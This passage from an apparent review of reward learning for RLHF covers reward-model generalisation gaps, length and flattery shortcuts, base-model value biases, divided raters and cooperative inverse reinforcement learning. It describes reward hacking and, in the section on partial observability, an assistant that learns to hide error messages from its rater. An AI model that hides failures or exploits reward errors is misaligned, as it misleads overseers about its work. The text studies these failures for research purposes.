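In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, the shortcut worked about as well as the longer procedure or better. Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to judge summaries of forum posts. It chose the shortcut's summaries over ones written by people about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. For news articles, which neither method had used in training, the figures were 36% and 26%.

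However, direct training does not determine the probabilities of answers that nobody has compared. Add a third answer, C, to the example, and suppose the reference policy gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. A policy that gives A 79%, B 11% and C 10% fits the comparisons of A and B, but so does one that gives A 44%, B 6% and C 50%, because the odds between A and B are the same. The second policy implies a reward of about 0.8 for C and about 0 for A, although no rater has seen C.

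### A small average error can still lead to a bad policy

Training on a learnt reward changes the answers a language model gives, so the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in the reward model's accuracy between these two sets of answers the reward-model generalisation gap. This gap can be very large even when the reward model does well on its training data.

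Suppose one answer in a million falsely claims that a doctor has checked it. Ordinary answers are worth 0 and one with the false claim is worth −5, but the reward model scores it 5. A dataset of 77,000 comparisons contains 154,000 answers, so it probably includes no example of the claim. On answers like those in the data, the mean squared error is 10²/1,000,000 = 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error is 0.01. But a language model that makes the claim in every answer has a regret of 5 per answer.

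A general inequality links the two kinds of error:

average error on new answers ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root mean squared error on old answers.

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence, which is large when the new policy often gives answers that were rare in the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls √(1 + χ²) the coverage coefficient, and separates the part due to new prompts from the part due to the new policy. When the language model always makes a claim that appeared in one answer in a million, the coefficient is √1,000,000 = 1,000. The maximum error under the inequality is then 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which equals the error in the example.

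The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits this damage by an amount that depends heavily on λ. By the formula for the best policy, a score advantage of 5 multiplies the odds of the false claim by exp(5/λ). The claim appears in 0.015% of answers when λ is 1, about 2% when λ is 0.5, and 99.8% when λ is 0.25. But a large λ also holds back real improvements. If two answers start out equally likely and one is better by 1, the language model gives the better one 98% of the time when λ is 0.25 but only 73% of the time when λ is 1.

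These figures describe the exact optimum. Actual training reinforces only the answers that the language model produces, so it might never reinforce one that starts with a probability of one in a million. Training can more easily find a feature that can grow gradually, such as length.

Length also shows why more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose an answer of L hundred words is worth 4L − L², so the ideal length is 200 words. People compare only answers of 100 and 200 words, which are worth 3 and 4. A reward model that adds 1 for every hundred words fits these comparisons perfectly. It also rates a 400-word answer 3 higher than a 100-word one, although the longer answer is worth 3 less. If people had compared answers of 300 and 400 words instead, a reward model of the same form would have subtracted 3 for every hundred words.

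*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old answers is usually not the one that best fits the new answers. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. The paper proposes correcting the reward model as the language model's answers change. A more flexible reward model could represent the curve in the example, but comparisons of 100- and 200-word answers don't determine what it predicts at 400 words.

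### Features that merely accompany quality

A reward model may also learn the wrong reason for a preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely short. Suppose every comparison pairs a long, complete answer with a short, incomplete one, and people choose the long, complete answer 73% of the time. The implied reward gap of 1 might come entirely from completeness, entirely from length, or from both. If a short, incomplete answer is worth 0, a long, incomplete answer could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

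They use the theory of causal inference to state what the data would need. If a set of features captures everything about a text that people care about, every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing in the comparisons. Raters would have to see some short, complete answers and some long, incomplete ones, for example, but not every possible text. The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. People may want a summary to be more concise than a story, so comparisons of summaries alone could teach a reward model to favour stories that are too short.

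Developers can handle a known problem such as length by giving the reward model a separate component for it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require naming the problem in advance. The method splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. It trains a second predictor to guess people's preferences from the other part, while adjusting the network to make that guess as hard as possible. It also limits how much information the scoring part can carry.

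In Yang and colleagues' experiments with mathematics and dialogue, the resulting reward models were more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery. However, the method can't determine which features people value. If longer answers win more often in the data, length helps to predict preferences, so the method may keep it in the part that determines the score. The improvement probably comes from limiting that part's information, which favours simple explanations of the data, but whether those explanations are right still depends on the comparisons.

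Small changes in wording can expose these shortcuts. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model compared two answers to a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. It preferred the correct answer, 2 August 1776, to 4 July. Its preference reversed when the researchers kept both dates but added a warning that the correct answer might be harmful and a statement that the other was helpful and safe.

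The paper's remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers find the features that become unusually active after such changes and either suppress them or train a small correction to the score. Both versions reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining the reward model. But identifying the unstable features requires pairs of original and altered answers, so a developer can't count on the same protection against a shortcut nobody has thought to test.

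### Leanings from the original language model

A reward model outputs a score even when its training data don't determine one. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) provided early evidence of how much such scores can vary. It compared 25 reward models and found that they were about equally accurate on test data resembling their training data but disagreed on other data. When the reward models chose the best of 16 answers, two whose underlying language models came from separate pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Those that shared a pretraining run agreed considerably more.

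One response was to combine several reward models in the hope that their mistakes would cancel. *Helping or Herding?* found that this reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model, but did not eliminate it. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) then proved that many methods that penalise departures from a reference policy also remain open to reward hacking. Later work on cautious decisions tries to use disagreement between reward models as a warning.

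In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that part of the disagreement in 2023 is systematic rather than random. They examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded how it ranked a list of possible one-word answers.

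The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Both patterns reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

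The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring words, which matter most for training. On average, the top ten for a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for a Llama-based one included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Most of the Gemma-based reward models were much larger than the Llama-based ones, and their developers used various datasets, so this comparison can't prove that the original language model caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the language models themselves, and found that the probabilities Gemma and Llama gave to these words already differed in the same way, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions.

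The researchers also used a version of the formula behind direct preference optimisation. It treats one language model as the reference policy and another as the trained one, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is a reward that would turn the first into the second. They weighted this reward by how often the models use each word, to keep very rare words from dominating. The reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they tested, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

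Finally, they trained their own reward models on a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same until the end, after 77,000 comparisons. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the amount of data mattered but its source made little difference. It took about 100,000 comparisons to largely offset the difference between Gemma and Llama.

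A reward model built on Alibaba's language model Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, even after more than 100,000 comparisons. Two other reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to produce text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

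We would expect these results from partial identifiability. Ordinary comparisons of answers probably contain little evidence about whether freedom is better than love, so the base model's tendencies persist after training. The experiments show that a developer can introduce a preference that no rater expressed, just by choosing one base model over another. They don't show how much these tendencies affect an ordinary conversation, because they mostly used one-word answers, neither of which was wrong.

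### Equal accuracy, different training

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gaps between scores largely determine how fast a language model learns.

In the usual training method, called policy gradient, the language model gives several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. If all the likely answers score almost the same, the scores provide little signal for training. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. The language model gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, while another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both rank every pair correctly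 and use the same range. But the variance of the scores across the language model's answers is 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.0001 with the second.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In this example, a variance 2,500 times smaller makes the bound about 14 times larger. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a high score to one good answer that the language model already produces fairly often.

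They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. An existing high-quality reward model stood in for human raters and supplied the true reward. They trained several reward models on its judgments, using different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also shrank the differences between answers' true rewards without changing the rankings. All the rewards were on a common scale.

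| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt only from the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learnt from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learnt only from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

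The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward that they had designed to be slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

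Part of the problem is that accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps in reward, even though noisy comparisons provide information about it. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, a reward model with a gap of 0.02 between them predicts 50.5%, so a developer who checked its predicted probabilities would notice the mistake. But correct gaps don't guarantee fast training. In the first couple of passes, one of the learnt reward models worked better than the true reward, which had a lower variance.

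This advantage doesn't last with longer training. The true reward levels off sooner under a learnt reward model and may then fall, as the language model exploits the reward model's errors. The reward models most prone to this were accurate on the dataset's answers but less accurate on the language model's own, so a good score on a standard benchmark can be misleading. Accuracy matters more if the developer skips policy gradient and picks the highest-scoring of several answers, because a perfectly accurate reward model is then always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

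The best reward model also depends on the language model. A high score for an excellent answer helps only if the language model sometimes gives that answer. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance in its scores every time and produced the largest increase in those scores, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest increase in the true reward. Developers choosing between reward models therefore need to test them on answers from the language model they intend to train.

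## Raters who disagree or see only part of what happened (2023–2026)

A reward model can predict exactly how often raters choose each answer and still misrepresent their preferences. If raters choose answer A over answer B half the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score. Every rater may find the answers equally good, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, in which case the equal scores match no rater's preferences. Collecting more pooled choices doesn't help, because they look the same in both cases.

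In the first case, a chatbot can give either answer. In the second, always giving A lets down half the users, so the chatbot would do better to find out which kind of user is asking.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The most common case is the rater's identity, because developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. Hidden context can also be a lapse of judgement, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater was following.

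They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule that works the same way, is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another option. For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

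| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority of raters prefers A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that only 42% of raters would choose A over B, although 60% do.

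This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until the answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average. B's perfect record against C therefore raises its score relative to A's. If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B, and the chatbot would have given A instead. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because its ranking depends on how developers sample the alternatives, even with infinite data.

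Raters may also gain by lying, as voters can under the Borda rule. If the 60% pretended B was the worst answer, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) is more favourable to the standard method. It proves that, under assumptions it describes as mild and realistic, an option that a majority prefers to every other gets the highest score. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), this result assumes that a single rater judges each pair. Each option then either wins or loses each comparison, so an option that beats all the others has the highest possible average win rate. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person, whose preference may differ from that of most raters.

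Sometimes no single reward fits the pooled choices. Dong and colleagues give an example in which raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would produce this pattern. To match these figures, A would have to score log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, although every rater has a clear favourite.

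Dong and colleagues found that describing answers in more detail lets a reward model tell more of them apart but also exposes more of these cycles. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. An even split between two camps of raters produces no such cycle, so a developer who looks only for a poor fit will miss the split.

### Majorities and averages

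Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score answers higher when they omit the grant, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

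Suppose 80% of users prefer essay tips to grant information by 1.1, and the other 20% prefer grant information by 20. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1, about three quarters of the first group and almost none of the second choose the tips, so the tips win about 60% of the time. They would win just as often if everyone preferred them by 0.4, but then the tips would be better on average by 0.4, whereas with the two groups grant information is better on average by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1.1 ≈ 3.1.

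Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from such comparisons. In the special case where hidden context affects every option like independent random noise from the same distribution, the learnt ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because income affects the value of one answer much more than the other.

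Whether the average is the right target is a separate question. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls satisfying users on average a minimal requirement and says it isn't clear that current methods meet it. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average. They reason that adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of that group's choices, so it shouldn't change which answer is best for the population. Only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards meets this condition, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally.

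But averaging assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, and choices can't establish that, because strong preferences and careful answers can produce the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda counts give extreme preferences less weight, which is a defect in the grant example but could reduce this danger in other cases.

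### Finding the camps

The 2026 position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that no amount of pooled pairwise data can reveal both the size of each subgroup and what its members want. In the grant example, a 60% share for the tips could come from a population with uniform preferences or from several different mixtures of opposed groups.

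In the paper's simulation, two groups had opposite preferences over five attributes of an answer. A reward model trained on both groups together gave every attribute a weight close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the population as a whole but about eight times as large, 0.06 to 0.07, within each group. This shows that a good overall fit can hide such a conflict, but because the groups were artificial, it doesn't show how often that happens. The paper recommends that researchers disclose which groups their raters belong to and report errors within each group.

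One remedy is to record which answers came from the same person. Suppose each rater compares A and B twice, with enough time in between to forget the first answer. Indifferent raters who choose at random will repeat their choice half the time, while raters with firm but opposing preferences will almost always repeat theirs. Shirali and colleagues use a related idea, pairing each comparison with another by the same rater, and show that this is enough to partially correct direct preference optimisation.

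If every type of user judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues can train a policy that converges to the best one for the average user, but their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct training method with this guarantee can use the other pairs. A developer who wants to use the disagreements therefore has to train separate reward models, which takes more resources.

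Another remedy is to ask people to rank three or more answers instead of choosing between two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that binary comparisons are not enough to identify the preferences in a population when each person gives only a limited number of them, even with infinitely many people, whereas rankings are enough even if they are incomplete.

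Full rankings can distinguish disagreement from indifference when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if raters had no preference and produced all six rankings equally often. But B always comes second when the raters disagree in this way, and only a third of the time when they have no preference.

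Richer questions still require a suitable model of the answers. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn that existing algorithms can reward responses people don't prefer, because the algorithms assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option never changes the odds between the others. Suppose raters split evenly between a poem and a story, and the developer adds a second, nearly identical poem. The two poems will probably split the choices of raters who prefer poetry, so each gets 25% and the story gets 50%. A model that makes this assumption gives the story a reward log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than either poem's, although the first poem is no worse than before.

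### Measuring the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. In one version of their method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer could take such a drop as a warning that the data lack information that affected the ratings.

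The missing context also affected safety. One test compared the scores of harmful and safe replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the low end of its range of possible scores reduced this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

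One version of this method describes raters' opinions of each answer by a bell curve with a mean r and a spread s. The probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise choices can't determine these numbers. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does doubling every mean and every spread. When two answers have the same mean, the raters split evenly whatever the spreads are.

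Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether it reaches a low and a high standard of quality, such as "acceptable" and "good". If the standards are at τ₁ and τ₂, and shares q₁ and q₂ of the labels say yes, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  r = τ₁ + s z₁,

where z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Put the standards at 0 and 1, and suppose 84% call an answer acceptable and 16% call it good. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the spread is 0.5 and the mean is 0.5. If another answer gets 60% and 40%, z₁ is 0.25 and z₂ is −0.25, so its mean is also 0.5 but its spread is 2. A direct comparison would split 50–50 and reveal nothing about this difference.

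Fang and colleagues' method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided raters. However, the datasets' labels came from other reward models or from scores by AI judges and human annotators, so the result depends on whether those scores measure what the original raters cared about. The method also assumes a bell curve, but two camps at opposite extremes can have the same mean and spread as a population with a wide range of moderate views.

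### Judging what seems to have happened

Even a single rater with one stable reward can give misleading comparisons, because people judge what they believe happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who sees only a log.

| Outcome | Log | True return | Value to the rater who sees the log |
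|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | "Installed" | 4 | 4 |
| Installation fails, error visible | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Empty | −3 | −0.3 |
| No attempt | Empty | 0 | −0.3 |

A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, so they value the log at 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.3. Suppose half of all installations work. Trying openly has a true return of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which the rater judges correctly. Trying with errors hidden has a true return of only 0.5, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.85. A reward model trained on the rater's comparisons as if they were accurate will therefore reward the assistant for hiding errors. Trying openly looks better to the rater only if they think the chance that an empty log hides a failure is above two thirds.

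Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a learnt policy both looks better to the rater than the truly best policy and makes the rater overestimate the return by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The opposite failure is called overjustification. The policy makes the rater underestimate the return by less, but it also lowers the true return. Suppose a different program installs silently, and a successful installation is worth 4, or 3 if the assistant prints a long report that the rater has to read. A rater who sees an empty log thinks success and no attempt, which is worth 0, are equally likely, and so values the result at 2. The assistant learns to print the report because the rater then values the result at 3, even though a silent installation is actually worth 4.

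Lang and colleagues proved that if each course of events always produces the same observations, and training on such comparisons favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, then the suboptimal policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

A developer who knows what the rater believes can try to correct for those beliefs. Let G list the true return of every possible course of events, and let B be a table whose rows give the probabilities the rater assigns to each course of events after each observation. If the rater is Boltzmann-rational given these beliefs, their choices depend only on BG, the return they expect after each observation. Adding D to G therefore does not change their choices if BD = 0.

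In the installation example, D could add 9 to the return of a hidden failure and subtract 1 from the return of making no attempt, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The returns are then 6 and −1, and an empty log is still worth −0.3. No number of comparisons between logs can rule this reward out, even though the developer's model of the rater is perfectly accurate. But a hidden failure is now worth more than a success, so the best policy changes to hiding errors. Potential shaping, by contrast, doesn't change which policy is best.

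Lang and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding it. The comparisons determine the return up to a constant if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Here ker B is the set of all D with BD = 0, and im Γ is the set of return functions that some reward on states can produce. In other words, every possible nonzero difference in returns must change the rater's expected return after at least one observation.

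Better observations can meet this condition without showing the rater everything. Suppose the log also records disk use, and the rater is 60% sure of a hidden failure when an otherwise empty log shows a change in disk use. If D changes the return of a hidden failure by x and that of no attempt by y, it now has to satisfy both 0.1x + 0.9y = 0 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0. Only x = y = 0 satisfies both, so the comparisons determine both returns even though the rater is never certain what happened. The structure of the task can also help, because returns must be sums of rewards for individual states, and in one of Lang and colleagues' examples this restriction alone removes the ambiguity.

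When the condition holds, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But if the rater's beliefs barely differ between observations, the calculation magnifies errors, as it does when an observer compares two nearly identical environments.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four cases where standard training failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the return was still ambiguous. It failed in the fourth case because of the same ambiguity. Applying the method to people is harder, since nobody can write down a probability for every possible course of events, and raters don't think that way.

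### Simpler models of belief

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests describing what raters believe in terms of a few features they care about. In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball.

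Suppose a rater believes the feature "ball grasped" has strength 0.9 in a video and values the video at 9. A standard reward model would assign the hovering hand a return of 9. Using a model of the rater's belief, an observer would infer that a full grasp is worth 9/0.9 = 10, and could then assign a return of 0 to the hovering hand, which has grasped nothing. With several features, the observer needs observations that give the rater sufficiently varied beliefs, for the same reason as before.

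The developer may not know which features the rater uses. Lang and Forré show that the developer can instead use a more flexible model, provided that it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true belief model allows and that the observations still determine its returns. A more flexible model is more likely to meet the first requirement but needs more observations to meet the second. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is theoretical.

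Raters' preferences also depend on what they expect the agent to do next. In a study with human participants, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect which behaviour people prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. For example, a rater might approve of a robot taking a short cut along a cliff if they expect it to keep its balance. The paper's simulations suggest that raters often give less useful feedback when they assume the agent will act optimally.

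The learner can also have a limited view. A chatbot sees a user's words but not the user's goals, and two conversations that end with the same message may call for different replies. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the hidden state from the history, using a learnt model of how the state changes. An error in that model distorts the estimated states, and therefore the features of the trajectories that people compared and the reward learnt from them. Their bound has one term that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another that shrinks only when the model of the hidden state improves.

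The guarantee requires

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap across different current states, and κ_Φ measures how much the possible observations overlap. Each runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If κ_Φ is 0.5, the condition requires κ_P to be above 0.6, so the influence of earlier states must fade quickly. If a user's goal stays the same throughout a conversation, κ_P is zero and the condition fails for every κ_Φ. The theorem then gives no guarantee, but the method may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

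### Choices without a settled preference

All of these corrections assume that there is a preference to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine people's answers. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no stable opinion. Other people construct a preference on the spot, so their answers depend on how the question is worded. For example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

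Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A smaller panel would be expected to reverse some close votes anyway. But they also found that the inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction, so averaging over more annotators of the same kind would not remove it. The figures don't show that the remaining annotators were right, since people who answer consistently may also hold different values from those who don't.

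Consistency is also an imperfect test because annotators can each be consistent while interpreting the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions in such cases, whereas a real difference in values might call for personalised chatbots.

People may also fail to notice that a recorded preference isn't theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and people missed 91% of the swaps. This fits the view that many of the preferences were weak or constructed on the spot. It is weaker evidence that the original choices were meaningless, because someone can choose the better text for a good reason and then forget which they chose.

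A person may also have firm values that don't rank two options. Suppose a patient has to choose between a blunt but complete explanation of a diagnosis and a gentle but vaguer one, and can't say that either is better or that they are equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine, because they may choose differently each time.

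Slightly improving one option can help distinguish this from indifference. Suppose the patient chooses each explanation half the time, and chooses a corrected version of the blunt one over the original 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they will also choose the corrected version over the gentle one 95% of the time. If they still choose it only about half the time, no single reward fits all three rates. Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" would be more direct, although some might use it to avoid hard questions.

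A reward model can still be useful despite these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it, provided the variation comes from considerations that matter to the person and not from the order or wording of the question. In many comparisons, one answer is also clearly better than the other. When two answers are incomparable, the chatbot still has to give a reply, and either may be acceptable. A score that summarises the raters' choices can be enough for choosing a reply in conditions like those they faced, even if no stable reward produced those choices. The same score would be a poor guide to how much the patient would give up to get one explanation instead of the other.

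## Choosing actions while several rewards remain possible (2016–2026)

A system often has to act before anyone knows which of the remaining rewards is right, and sometimes nobody will ever know. Researchers have proposed averaging over the rewards, asking the person, avoiding whatever is in doubt, and limiting the worst possible loss. These proposals can lead to different actions and have different guarantees.

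### Why the prior decides

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method gives every reward a probability. The observer starts with a prior, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies each one by the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward. For data D and two rewards, this gives

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both rewards predict the same behaviour, the first bracket equals 1 for any data, so the ratio stays at its starting value. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about any two explanations of a person that predict the same behaviour.

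Suppose an observer of a noisy person in the café example assigns prior probabilities of 50% to Reward 1, 10% to Reward 2, and 40% to the reward for getting out of the house. With a β of 1, a person in the café stays 73% of the time under the last reward and 87% of the time under the other two. If the person really has Reward 1, a long record eliminates the last reward and leaves the others with 83% and 17%. The five-to-one ratio between these figures comes entirely from the prior, not from the observed choices.

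A system can maximise its average return by averaging the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and planning for the result. This works well for choosing actions in the café, where Rewards 1 and 2 agree. It works less well for the friend who decides where the person starts the day, because the choice depends on the friend's prior. Starting in the café is worth 10 under Reward 1 and 0 under Reward 2, so it averages 8.3, and the friend chooses home, which is worth 9 under both. A friend whose prior favoured Reward 1 by ten to one would get an average of 9.1 and choose the café, and the two friends could still disagree after watching the person together for years.

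*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian method to the objectives of language models and measures how ambiguous the reward is by the spread of the resulting probabilities. A wide spread is a useful warning, but part of it comes from the prior. Suppose politeness and length always rise together, so that unlimited data show only that their weights add up to 1. If the prior for each weight is an independent bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate for politeness is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Doubling the prior's standard deviation doubles the final one to 1.41.

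### Letting the person teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game, now often called an assistance game, between a human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward, so the robot gains by learning it and the human gains by teaching it. If the robot learns that someone likes coffee in the morning, it should get coffee for that person rather than copy the desire and get coffee for itself.

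In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. A human who chooses without considering the robot makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. After seeing two paperclips, the robot estimates θ at 0.75 on average, so it makes 90 paperclips. If θ is really 0.52, these are worth 46.8, while 50 of each would have been worth 50.

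A human who anticipates this makes one item of each kind instead, losing 0.04 in immediate reward but gaining 3.2 later. This is worthwhile when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the robot can't infer θ exactly from the human's choice, but it learns enough to choose the best action.

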